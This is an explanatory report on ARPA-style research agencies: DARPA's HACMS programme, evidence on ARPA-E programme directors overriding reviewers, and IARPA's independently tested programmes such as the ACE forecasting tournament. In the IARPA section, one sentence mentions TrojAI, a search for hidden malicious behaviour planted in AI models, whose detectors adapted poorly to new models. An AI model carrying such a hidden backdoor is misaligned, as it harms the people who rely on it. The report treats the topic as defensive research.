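# Research agencies modelled on DARPA, and their use for AI safety research

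## What is the ARPA model, and what would count as carrying it over?

The ARPA model is a way of funding research in which an agency hires a scientist or engineer for a few years as a programme manager. That person designs a programme with a fixed end, picks the research teams, and redirects or stops their work as results come in. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which President Eisenhower set up inside the US Department of Defense in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. It became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in 1972. The United States has since added similar agencies for intelligence (IARPA), energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H). Germany has founded SPRIND, and the United Kingdom ARIA, whose £59m Safeguarded AI programme applies the model to AI safety.

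DARPA's job is to protect the US military from technological surprises and to create some of its own. It has no laboratories, and instead funds work at universities, companies and government laboratories. In fiscal 2024 it had about $4.1 billion and some 250 staff, nearly 100 of them programme managers, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), a comparison of six agencies for the Dutch government. Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director from 2012 to 2017, counts among its results the network that became the internet and the first mRNA vaccines to go into people. She and another former director, Stefanie Tompkins, explained how the agency works in oral evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Financing and scaling UK science and technology*, 2025).

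### One programme, from idea to hand-over

A DARPA director sets strategy largely by choosing whom to hire. As director, for instance, Tompkins hired the agency's first programme manager with a doctorate in anthropology because she expected new capabilities to come from the social sciences. A new manager serves for three to five years and must find a programme that is bold and only just feasible.

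High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was one such programme. It aimed to produce vehicle software that hackers could not break into remotely, using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model covers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) recall in *The HACMS program* that researchers had promised secure software through formal verification for decades but had not achieved it for programs large enough to be useful. They justified trying again by citing recent progress. The best automatic logic solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, while the best of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine. Other researchers had also proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, was functionally correct.

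To win approval, a DARPA manager answers a list of questions that George Heilmeier drew up as director in the 1970s. The manager must explain what they are trying to do, how people do it now, what is new in their approach, who will care, what it will cost, and how anyone will tell halfway through whether it is working. The manager has to convince an office director and then the head of the agency. Tompkins told the Science and Technology Committee that many decisions elsewhere in government go through three, four or five levels. She also said that much of the painful work before launch goes into deciding which results would justify stopping.

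DARPA then calls for proposals, and the manager chooses among them without having to consult outside reviewers. Managers can also bring together people who would not have applied together. The HACMS team for aircraft included the software company Galois, the Australian laboratory Data61, the aerospace firm Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota. It worked on an open-source quadcopter and a restricted machine, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, at the same time. Every researcher in the programme could try out tools on the quadcopter, and specialists with the right access would then apply those tools to the helicopter. This built a route to a military user into the programme from the start.

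The programme ran in three phases of 18 months, with an attack at the end of each. A "Red Team" of professional hackers first had six weeks of full access to the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over the quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. Sixteen months later the aircraft team handed over a rebuilt quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The team had proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The Red Team again had six weeks, along with the source code and all the documents, but failed to get in. Fisher and colleagues note that the test excluded physical access, the proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and an attacker could still jam the radio link. The rebuilt quadcopter also had only about 80 per cent of the original's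 satellite waypoint navigation.

HACMS had a good first phase, but many DARPA projects do not. The historian Alex Roland has suggested that 85 per cent of them miss their planned goals, a figure given in Bonvillian's *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* (2018). A manager faced with a poor result can change the milestones, move money or end the work. This active management usually means cutting a weak approach to fund a stronger one within the same programme. Tompkins said DARPA avoids taking partners' money at the outset because partners who have paid in are reluctant to let it quit. A project that misses its goal can still produce useful technology. The Cold War project Assault Breaker never produced the integrated long-range strike system it aimed for, but its technologies went into the JSTARS surveillance aircraft and the ATACMS missile.

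The remaining part of the model is transition, which means passing results to someone who will use, buy or regulate them. DARPA can build a prototype and look for someone to adopt it, but the armed services or a company must put it into production.

### How this differs from a peer-reviewed grant

With a conventional grant, the researcher proposes the idea. A panel of experts scores the proposals, the agency typically funds those with the best average scores, and the winners run their projects largely as they see fit. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that averaging favours proposals nobody strongly objects to, and they cite evidence that reviewers mark down novel ideas. Both tendencies could keep an agency from funding breakthroughs. ARPA-E's directors collect outside reviews, but they treat the scores as advice and often fund projects that a ranking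 would have rejected.

There is also evidence against the model, including a study by Pierre Azoulay himself and two other economists. They compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who are free to change direction, with similarly qualified scientists on National Institutes of Health grants, which tie them to aims set in advance. The Howard Hughes group published more high-impact papers. The ARPA model gives researchers less freedom, so this evidence suggests it would hurt exploratory work.

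Azoulay and colleagues argue that the programme manager takes over the exploration by picking the problem, backing several rival approaches and dropping the ones that fail. That is plausible, but it makes the quality of the research depend heavily on a few appointments. It also weakens accountability, because a manager who leaves after three years may face no consequences for a bad programme beyond a damaged reputation among researchers in the field.

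### The elements of the model and the fields it suits

Azoulay and colleagues reduce the model to four elements:

- *Organisational flexibility.* The agency stands apart from its parent department, has few layers of management, hires outside civil-service rules for fixed terms and can write unusual contracts quickly.
- *Programme design from below.* Managers, rather than ministers or committees, find the gaps worth filling.
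- *Discretion in selection.* Managers choose projects on their own judgement and build a varied portfolio.
- *Active management.* Managers keep control after the award and revise budgets, milestones and timetables.

The four researchers suggest that these practices work best together. Someone who picks risky projects but cannot stop the failures may do worse than a peer-review panel, and a person hired for independent judgement will expect to use it throughout. If so, a government that copies half the model may get much less than half the benefit. They present this as a hypothesis and note that nobody had yet studied these interactions in research funding. They drew the practices from only two agencies, DARPA and ARPA-E, after all four had worked on an official assessment of ARPA-E.

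DARPA has also changed over time. In the 1960s and 1990s its managers tended to publish broad calls for proposals and back good people. Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s pressed for milestones at which the agency would decide whether to continue or stop a project, and under Tether the share of funding that went to university researchers fell by half. A government that wants to copy DARPA has to choose which period's approach to follow.

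Azoulay and colleagues also set three conditions for a research field to suit the model. One is that the field needs a mission that can be broken down into measurable goals. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E would consider proposals for grid storage only if they projected a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The goal of a large US neuroscience programme, "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain", doesn't provide a measurable target like this.

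The technology should also be young. As research effort accumulates, performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The ARPA model suits the bottom of the curve, where an idea exists but few people have worked on it. It doesn't suit pure basic research or refining established products.

The last condition is that there is an obstacle between the laboratory and practical use. New energy technologies, for example, need a lot of capital and must compete with incumbents as soon as they reach the market. A public agency has less of a gap to fill in pharmaceuticals, because start-ups take drugs through early trials and larger firms then buy the start-ups.

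### Six agencies compared

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, which is considering its own National Agency for Disruptive Innovation, received a benchmark of six existing agencies in January 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, compiled it from statutes, budgets, annual reports and evaluations. Its researchers compared the agencies on the same dimensions, including governance, choice of problems, contracts, staffing and transition. Where they could, they checked the main claims against several sources, including interviews with insiders and former employees.

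The benchmark found the same way of working in defence, intelligence, energy and health agencies. The agencies differ most in who must accept the final result, which may be a military buyer, a regulator or insurer, or a market. The most relevant finding for anyone copying the model is that the manager's autonomy is a "lower-bound requirement". The benchmark argues that agencies revert to ordinary grant-making when committees take decisions back from managers. Most of the agencies have a light approval step at launch and then leave the manager free within an agreed budget.

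The benchmark compares how agencies operate, not what their programmes achieved. All six agencies were included because they follow the ARPA model, so there is no committee-run funder to compare them with. The claim about autonomy is therefore better read as part of the model's definition than as a finding. An agency whose committees can overrule a manager's cuts is no longer running the ARPA model, but the benchmark can't show whether its research gets worse. The benchmark's timetable is also optimistic in places. It allows four to ten weeks for designing a programme, whereas Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E directors could spend up to 18 months of a three-year contract on it.

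Agencies report money and staff in different ways and for different years, so the figures below are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Only the budget figures for ARPA-H and ARIA date from 2026. Most of the table draws on Renaissance Philanthropy. The American founding dates and ARPA-E's budget come from a guide by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and the latest ARPA-H figure comes from the agency's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026).

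| Agency | Founded | Legal form | Budget | Staff | Intended user of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 1958 | Agency in the US defence department | $4.1bn (fiscal 2024) | About 250 (2024) | Armed services |
| IARPA | 2006–07 | Part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Not itemised in public; estimates of a few hundred million dollars a year | About 100 (common estimate, undated) | Intelligence agencies |
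| ARPA-E | Authorised 2007, funded 2009 | Agency in the US energy department | $470m (fiscal 2023) | About 100 (undated) | Energy companies and investors |
| ARPA-H | 2022 | Agency in the US health department | $1.5bn (fiscal 2024); $945m requested for fiscal 2027 | Legal cap of 210 | Hospitals, regulators, insurers, companies |
| SPRIND | 2019 | Limited company in federal ownership | About €1bn over ten years | About 80 (March 2024) | Mostly new companies and their markets |
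| ARIA | Act 2022, established 2023 | Public body at arm's length from ministers | £220m a year (January 2026), rising to £400m by 2029/30 | 50 full-time equivalents (March 2025) | Varies by programme |

### Why a defence ministry is a special case

Of the four departments and offices that house the American agencies, the defence department is much the largest buyer of new technology. It can pay for a prototype, test it, and then buy the first products, which Bonvillian calls an "extended pipeline" from research to use. The sums are enormous beside DARPA's. For fiscal 2026 the US administration requested $295.3 billion in discretionary funding for defence procurement and research together, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defence research and development total for that year, in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), came to $210.4 billion, about fifty times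 DARPA's 2024 budget. (The Department of Defense has used both names since September 2025.)

The energy department does not buy energy technology in this way, so ARPA-E's projects need private customers in an industry that fossil-fuel companies dominate. ARPA-E's founders therefore gave it a full-time team, which DARPA lacked, to help projects reach a market. DARPA liked the idea enough to hire the team's director.

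Experts disagree about how much the buyer matters. The economist David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that having the military as a single customer was essential to DARPA's success. Azoulay and colleagues think the military's clear mission matters more, since the armed forces now make up only a small part of the demand for computers and microprocessors. Prabhakar partly supports both views, saying that government purchasing was essential to the American aerospace, semiconductor, computing and vaccine industries, but not to smartphones, biotechnology or the industries that grew up around the internet. Having a buyer in the same department doesn't guarantee a sale, either. Bonvillian describes how the armed services resisted stealth, drones and precision strike until successive defence secretaries pushed them through.

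The newer agencies thus mostly lack the advantage of an in-house buyer, though not every DARPA success needed one. DARPA also has unusual political freedom. Prabhakar said that no other part of government has as much freedom to change its plans during the year, and that DARPA built this trust over a long time. ARPA-E works in a more contested field, and Azoulay and colleagues say this is why it collects outside reviews at all. DARPA could also draw on many researchers in universities, federal laboratories and corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs, and a smaller country may not have such a large supply.

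### Three meanings of "carrying over"

Whether the ARPA model carries over can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. The first is whether an agency copied ARPA's practices. Its rules and records can settle this by showing how many people stand between the manager and the director, whether advisory committees have gained a veto, and how often managers stop or shrink a project. An agency's name is not evidence that it copied them. The Department of Homeland Security launched an HSARPA in 2002 but did not set it up adequately at the time, and much of the early staff, many of them from DARPA, left in frustration. The department's head of science and technology from 2009 to 2013 had to work on re-establishing it.

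Another question is whether the practices improved the research. This is a question of additionality, meaning what happened only because of the funding, and a list of successful projects cannot answer it. Answering it requires a comparison with similar work under other rules, over a long period, because a few rare successes may justify a whole portfolio and may take decades to appear. Roland has pointed out that even DARPA's success, and the idea that others can know and repeat the reasons for it, are assumptions, though widely shared and well supported ones.

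The last test is whether the agency has survived with its funding and independence intact. Congress authorised an agricultural version, AgARDA, in 2018, but it had still not opened by January 2024 for lack of funding. The first Trump administration proposed closing ARPA-E, but Congress kept it open. Survival and good research need not go together. ARPA-E's annual summit helped win it allies among investors, companies and universities, who argued for its budget long before anyone could know whether its technologies would change the energy system.

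## Did programme-manager discretion improve energy research at ARPA-E?

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but lets its programme directors overrule them, so researchers can see where directors and reviewers disagreed, which they cannot do at DARPA. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded in its early years had scores too low to win under a simple ranking, and they produced papers, patents and commercial interest about as often as the rest. Discretion clearly changed what the agency funded, with no obvious harm to early results. It is still unclear whether discretion improved the research, because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved.

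### How ARPA-E chooses and manages projects

A new programme usually begins as a pitch that a prospective director makes in a job interview, according to *Overview of ARPA-E*, part of a 2017 assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Once hired, the director spends months reading the literature, visiting laboratories and holding workshops, looking for a gap that neither companies nor other government programmes are filling. The other directors criticise the plan in a debate that the agency calls "constructive confrontation". If the head of the agency approves it, ARPA-E publishes a call for proposals with numerical targets. A 2010 programme called BEEST, for example, sought batteries for electric cars at $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200.

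Applicants first send a concept paper of five to seven pages. Outside experts score it, giving equal weight to likely impact and scientific merit, and the agency encourages the most promising applicants to submit a full proposal. Typically three reviewers then score each full proposal from one to five on four criteria. Impact, technical merit and the team's qualifications usually count for 30 per cent each, and the management plan for 10 per cent. Applicants can read the reviewers' comments and reply.

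A review board, usually chaired by the director who designed the programme, recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency makes the final decision but, according to staff interviews, nearly always follows the programme director's recommendation. In the agency's first six years, about 5 per cent of concept papers led to an award.

The winners then spend about 90 days negotiating milestones with the director. They start from the result they hope for and work backwards to the points at which ARPA-E will decide whether to continue. The agency sets aside each project's whole budget at the start, so that a later cut by Congress cannot leave it unfunded. Every quarter the director rates the project green, yellow or red, and may revise it or recommend ending it.

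At the time of the National Academies' assessment, ARPA-E had 13 "technology-to-market" advisers. Before a project team receives money, it must work with these advisers on a plan for getting its technology into use. The advisers later introduce the team to investors, companies and other government agencies. Young companies, especially those that had grown out of university research, told the assessment committee that the help worked well, but companies with their own marketing experience said it added little. The committee recommended matching the support to each team's needs, and warned that milestones about attracting investors could burden a project before anyone knew whether its technology worked. The committee could not measure the advisers' effect because there were too few of them and their record was too short.

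### The National Academies' assessment

The National Academies proposed ARPA-E in a 2005 report on American competitiveness. For their *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a committee was asked to judge whether the agency's structure suited its mission, how well it had adopted DARPA's practices, and what its projects had achieved. The committee used internal records up to the end of 2015, interviews with staff and funded teams, and case studies. It was not asked for a cost-benefit analysis, and thought the available data could not support one.

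Anna Goldstein, a consultant to the committee, compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other parts of the energy department. The Office of Science funds basic research. The Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) funds more applied work, mostly to improve existing technologies along planned routes. The comparison left out projects led by national laboratories.

| Funder | Awards with at least one paper | Awards with at least one patent | Award money per patent |
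|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 44% | 13% | $8.2m |
| Office of Science | 27% | 2% | $18.1m |
| EERE | 18% | 5% | $28.4m |

ARPA-E's awards were larger and slightly longer than those of the Office of Science. After Goldstein adjusted for these differences, awards from the two produced papers at the same rate. ARPA-E still led EERE in papers and both offices in patents.

These figures reflect well on ARPA-E as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of its directors' discretion. Basic research seldom leads straight to a patent, and work on established technologies may offer less to publish. ARPA-E funds work between the two, so it might have produced a similar mix of papers and patents even if peer reviewers had chosen the projects. It also attracts different applicants. Goldstein could adjust for the size, length and year of an award and the type of organisation that received it, but not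 for the initial quality of the idea. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reported that ARPA-E projects were five times as likely as similar awards from the other two offices to yield both a paper and a patent (ITIF, 2018), but the same doubt applies to that figure.

One of the committee's case studies covers SWITCHES, a programme that funded 14 projects on power transistors made from materials such as gallium nitride and diamond, which can handle higher voltages than silicon. The director, Tim Heidel, and his staff were in touch with each project ten or more times a year, and the agency cancelled two of the 14 within two years. The committee praised the management and the choice of projects. It also noted that most of the big semiconductor manufacturers had stayed out. This left few companies able to make the new devices if the research succeeded,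 a problem that a director's freedom to choose projects does little to solve.

The committee concluded that ARPA-E was "not failing and is not in need of reform". About a quarter of the projects had found further funding, and some of their technologies were starting to reach the market. But it said that it might take decades to learn whether any of them would transform the energy system. Most of the technologies had existed before ARPA-E supported them, so the agency could take only part of the credit for any success. The committee urged the agency to start tracking teams for at least ten years after their funding ended.

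### How often directors overrode the reviewers

Goldstein had also worked with Michael Kearney on a study for the committee about the directors' choices. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015 for programmes with a specific technical goal. It leaves out the agency's open calls, where several directors shared the decisions. ARPA-E selected 31 per cent of these 1,216 proposals.

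To identify overrides, they ranked the proposals in each programme by average score. If a director had chosen nine proposals, they counted any of those nine that ranked outside the top nine as "promoted". Among 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent were promoted. The share was 52 per cent when they ranked proposals by their lowest score and 47 per cent when they used the highest. If the directors had ignored the scores, the share promoted would have been close to 69 per cent, the share of all proposals that ARPA-E rejected. The directors therefore gave the scores some weight, but not much. An extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 percentage points if ARPA-E had funded only the top-ranked proposals.

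The committee put the share at 49 per cent in its own count, which used a slightly different method. The share ranged from about 30 per cent in some programmes to 91 per cent in others, so directors seem to have used their freedom very unevenly.

Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. They favoured a proposal that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another reviewer had given it a low score. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for a high top score held, but the evidence for a broader preference for disagreement became too weak to rely on.

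The researchers also searched the reviewers' comments for 15 words connected with novelty and risk. Only "creative" clearly predicted selection after they adjusted for the average score. It appeared in 2 per cent of reviews, and testing 15 words can produce a chance result, so this finding deserves less weight than the one about champions.

A director could override the reviewers without thinking they were wrong. Directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted several different routes to the same target. BEEST, for example, backed new battery anodes, new manufacturing processes and designs that did not use lithium. A director might therefore reject a proposal that scored well because they had already found a better one of the same kind. Reviewers could not make that judgement because each typically saw only a handful of proposals.

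### How the promoted projects did

Goldstein and Kearney then examined the results of the 165 finished projects, which had cost ARPA-E $393 million. By the end of 2015, 45 per cent had at least one paper and 42 per cent had at least one patent application. By early 2016, 32 per cent had some commercial or government follow-up, such as private investment, a new company or a partnership with another agency. The promoted projects did about as well as the others. Only two differences stood out in 15 comparisons. Projects that at least one reviewer had scored badly were 14 percentage points less likely to have a patent application and 11 points less likely to have produced any of the three kinds of result.

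The sample was too small to rule out sizeable differences in either direction. For example, projects with low average scores were 3 percentage points ahead on patent applications, but the margin of error was about 23 points.

A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E's directors rejected. The agency would have funded these in place of the promoted projects if it had followed the rankings. Because it didn't fund them, Goldstein and Kearney had no results for them. Every project they could observe had won a director's approval, including the ones that reviewers had scored highly.

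Equal results could mean that directors saw qualities in the low-scoring proposals that reviewers had missed. Results would also be equal if neither the scores nor the directors' judgement predicted papers and patents, in which case a peer-review panel might have done just as well. The finding does weaken one objection to the ARPA model, that letting one person overrule expert reviewers will waste money on poor projects.

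If directors chose riskier projects, the promoted group could also eventually contain more failures and more big successes while its average stayed the same. Six years of data could not show this. The ARPA-E studies also don't independently confirm one another, because Goldstein worked on all the main ones. Kearney disclosed that he is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

### Changing projects while they run

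Active management is harder to study than selection, because directors intervene in response to how a project is going. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used internal records to show that directors changed projects often, especially their timetables, and reacted more to poor performance than to good. Projects whose time or money was cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up at a similar size without cuts.

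This result is consistent with directors correctly identifying the weak projects. But stopping a project early can also prevent a paper or a patent, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The case for active management also depends on what the saved money achieved elsewhere, which the record of the shortened projects cannot show.

Directors mostly gave projects more time and money. On average they added $0.2 million and half a year, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, another chapter of the 2017 assessment. At least 45 per cent of projects gained or lost a milestone. ARPA-E ended only 25 projects early. The committee compared this with 440 completed projects but elsewhere counted only 234, so the rate was between 6 and 11 per cent. Nearly all the terminated projects had a red rating in their last quarter. However, no fixed rule required directors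 to end a project with red ratings, and some projects recovered after several red quarters and were completed.

The committee also looked at what happened when a director left. Terms are short, and 70 per cent of projects had at least one change of director. The committee found no harm from these changes, and projects with a new director were more likely to file for a patent. That may partly be because the committee allowed only for a project's planned length, and one that ran over had longer both to lose its director and to apply for a patent. Technical contractors who stay with a programme when its director leaves may also have softened the change. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that a project's success depends heavily on keeping the same director.

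### What happened to the start-ups

The best evidence on whether ARPA-E helped the organisations it funded comes from a comparison of young companies. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, followed 25 start-ups that won awards in 2010. They compared them with three other groups:

- *Rejected applicants.* These start-ups had applied to ARPA-E in the same round and lost, but the agency thought enough of their ideas to publicise them.
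- *EERE start-ups.* These received money from EERE in 2010.
- *Other clean-technology start-ups.* These had not received EERE money in 2010, and the researchers did not identify them as ARPA-E applicants.

The full dataset covered 1,287 companies, all five years old or younger in 2010. The researchers adjusted for each company's age, its branch of clean technology, and the patents and venture capital it already had. They then repeated the analysis on 238 companies that closely matched the ARPA-E group on these points.

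From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar start-ups, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times in the matched set. Neither the rejected applicants nor the EERE companies patented more than other start-ups. This makes it unlikely that the difference arose simply because inventive companies apply to ARPA-E, or that any government money would have had the same effect.

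The study does not show that ARPA-E caused the extra patents. ARPA-E's directors may have picked companies that were about to patent anyway, using information about their technology that does not appear in any dataset. Directors could also have encouraged companies to file, since ARPA-E celebrates patents as a sign of success, and a company can file more patents without inventing more. The rejected companies are also an imperfect comparison group, because they came from a list that covered only 18 per cent of that year's rejected applications and included only applicants who had agreed to be listed publicly.

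The ARPA-E companies had no clear advantage over other clean-technology start-ups in business results. They were not significantly more likely to survive until 2019, be acquired or go public, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital by the end of 2017. But with only 25 companies, the study could have missed a large effect. The plausible range for venture capital was 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount that similar companies raised.

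The award winners did much better than the rejected applicants, which raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of other similar start-ups. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that ARPA-E may attract companies with unusually risky or expensive plans, and that an award may have helped the winners catch up. ARPA-E may instead have chosen the stronger businesses. Before 2010, 56 per cent of the winners had venture capital, against 18 per cent of the rejected companies. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but investors may have known things about those companies that the researchers did not.

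### Money raised is not money caused

In 2016 ARPA-E announced that 45 of its projects had attracted more than $1.25 billion in private funding and that 36 had led to new companies. These figures don't measure how much the awards contributed. Some of the investors would have funded the projects anyway, and more than half of the start-ups in the 2020 study had private backers before ARPA-E chose them.

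The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict between studies. ITIF (2017) reported that companies with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups and were especially likely to reach the top tenth of fundraisers. The raw figures in the 2020 study also favoured ARPA-E companies, 52 per cent of which raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40 per cent of other start-ups. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the companies' characteristics before the award.

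An ARPA-E spokesperson complained to Physics Today that the 2020 study had left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored (*ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*). This is a fair point, because all 20 new companies in the National Academies' data had come out of universities. But to show whether ARPA-E's funding made a difference, the study would also need a comparison group of companies from similar university projects that the agency had not funded.

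A more direct approach is to ask what would have happened without the agency. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *ARPA-E Funding Certainty Matters* argues that most projects would have stopped or taken at least a decade to reach the market, citing a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Investment firms told the auditors that they generally did not fund unproven technologies. This makes it plausible that ARPA-E paid for work that would not have happened otherwise. But the evidence is weaker than a comparison group would provide, because it depends on people's guesses about a situation they never faced.

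All of these comparisons concern the agency's early years. ARPA-E has funded more than 1,000 projects, according to the government news site ExecutiveGov, whereas the study of overrides covers 165 and the start-up study covers a single year's awards. That year was unusual because the agency was new and was spending a one-off $400 million from the 2009 economic stimulus. Nine of the 25 start-ups worked on energy storage, so the results apply more to that field than to clean energy in general.

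If later companies have similar business results, better selection by programme directors probably won't be enough to improve them. Goldstein and colleagues point to the cost of building and demonstrating energy hardware after the research is done. They suggest more public money for demonstration projects, help from national laboratories and government purchases of new products, most of which programme directors don't control.

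## What has IARPA shown by testing its own programmes?

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, pays a separate team to measure its programmes' results, whereas at ARPA-E the director who chose a project also rates its progress. IARPA's approach has produced unusually clear evidence about two programmes. ACE, a forecasting tournament, produced a much better way to combine many people's predictions, but intelligence agencies hardly used it. TrojAI, a search for hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, produced detectors that often worked in tests but adapted poorly to new kinds of model. There is much less public evidence about the agency as a whole.

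### How IARPA works

IARPA's first director, Lisa Porter, had been a programme manager at DARPA and set out to copy its strengths. Much of what is publicly known about how IARPA works comes from Jason Matheny, its director in 2017, whose account is in Bonvillian's *IARPA* (2019). IARPA had about 25 programme managers, a quarter as many as DARPA. Each manager answers Heilmeier's questions to get a programme approved by the director and deputy director, then writes the call for proposals, leads the reviews and runs the programme. IARPA has no laboratory of its own. Universities and small firms each received about a third of its funding, and large firms and government laboratories shared the rest.

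Many IARPA programmes are tournaments in which several teams pursue the same goal and compete on the same metrics. IARPA spends about 25 per cent of its budget on independent testing and evaluation. Every six months, senior staff, outside reviewers and the intended users review whether each team should keep its funding, and IARPA typically cuts at least one team in each phase. It therefore stops work more routinely than ARPA-E, where directors seldom ended projects early.

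IARPA's research is intended for intelligence agencies, and some of it, such as work on processing languages of little commercial interest, has few other potential buyers. IARPA invites these agencies to programme pitches and reviews, and a full-time chief of technology transition works with them. But IARPA only does research and development, so another agency must agree to run the finished system.

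Matheny reported that 70 per cent of programmes past their midpoint had achieved at least one transition to an intelligence agency. Bonvillian repeats the figure without defining "transition" or citing an independent count. The term could cover anything from a tool that analysts use every day to software that an agency received and never used.

### The ACE forecasting tournament

IARPA funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) from 2010 to 2015 to improve forecasts of world events. Five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers and looked for the best way to combine their predictions. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme's forecasting tournament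 covered more than 500 questions over four years.

Every day, each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who later scored them against what happened. The target was to beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by more than 50 per cent, according to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*.

IARPA used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 90 per cent likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is 1.62. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5, so confident forecasts do better than that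 only if they are usually right.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its best methods beat the control group by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The government case study gives a margin over the control group of about 70 per cent. Neither account explains the difference, but both figures are above the target. The percentages seem to be reductions in the Brier score, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If so, a 60 per cent improvement would cut a score of 0.30 to 0.12.

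After the second year IARPA stopped funding the other four teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, a magazine article.

The Good Judgment Project gave some volunteers a short course in probability and put some of them into teams. When it combined their forecasts, it gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result closer to 0 or 100 per cent. An average of 70 per cent might become 90 per cent, for example. The reasoning was that each person knows only part of what the group knows, so a simple average tends to be too cautious. The project also placed its best 2 per cent of forecasters, the "superforecasters", in teams of their own. Mellers and colleagues report these average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

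| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The tournament compared whole teams, so it could not show which of their practices mattered. Four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough volunteers, and part of the winning team's lead may have come from having more volunteers, and more motivated ones.

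To separate the causes, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned most of its volunteers to training or no training, and to work alone or together. It concluded that both training and teamwork helped. A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, estimated each person's underlying ability with a statistical model. After adjusting for other variables, it found that the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. This makes it less certain what another organisation should copy, but does not affect the project's victory, which rested on the accuracy of its combined forecasts.

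### Did intelligence agencies use the results?

The control group consisted of volunteers, so beating it did not show that ACE's methods were better than professional intelligence analysis. The closest evidence is from a prediction market that IARPA and another office under the Director of National Intelligence opened on a classified network in 2010. Analysts traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, and the price served as an estimate of its probability. AI Impacts quotes a claim that the Good Judgment Project beat this market by 25 or 30 per cent, although the traders had access to classified information. But analysts tend to specialise, and many may have been forecasting outside their own subjects.

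*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the market. Most reports express likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate than those in the reports.

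The psychologist David Mandel disputed this in a commentary, *Too soon to tell* (2019). The five readers had given their own forecasts before they saw the reports, and their estimates of what the reports implied correlated strongly with those forecasts. The study may therefore have measured the readers' opinions as much as the reports. The readers' own forecasts, made alone, were also about as accurate as the market's, with average Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. Mandel thought the market might still be better, but said a fair test would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way. IARPA requires such direct comparisons within its own programmes.

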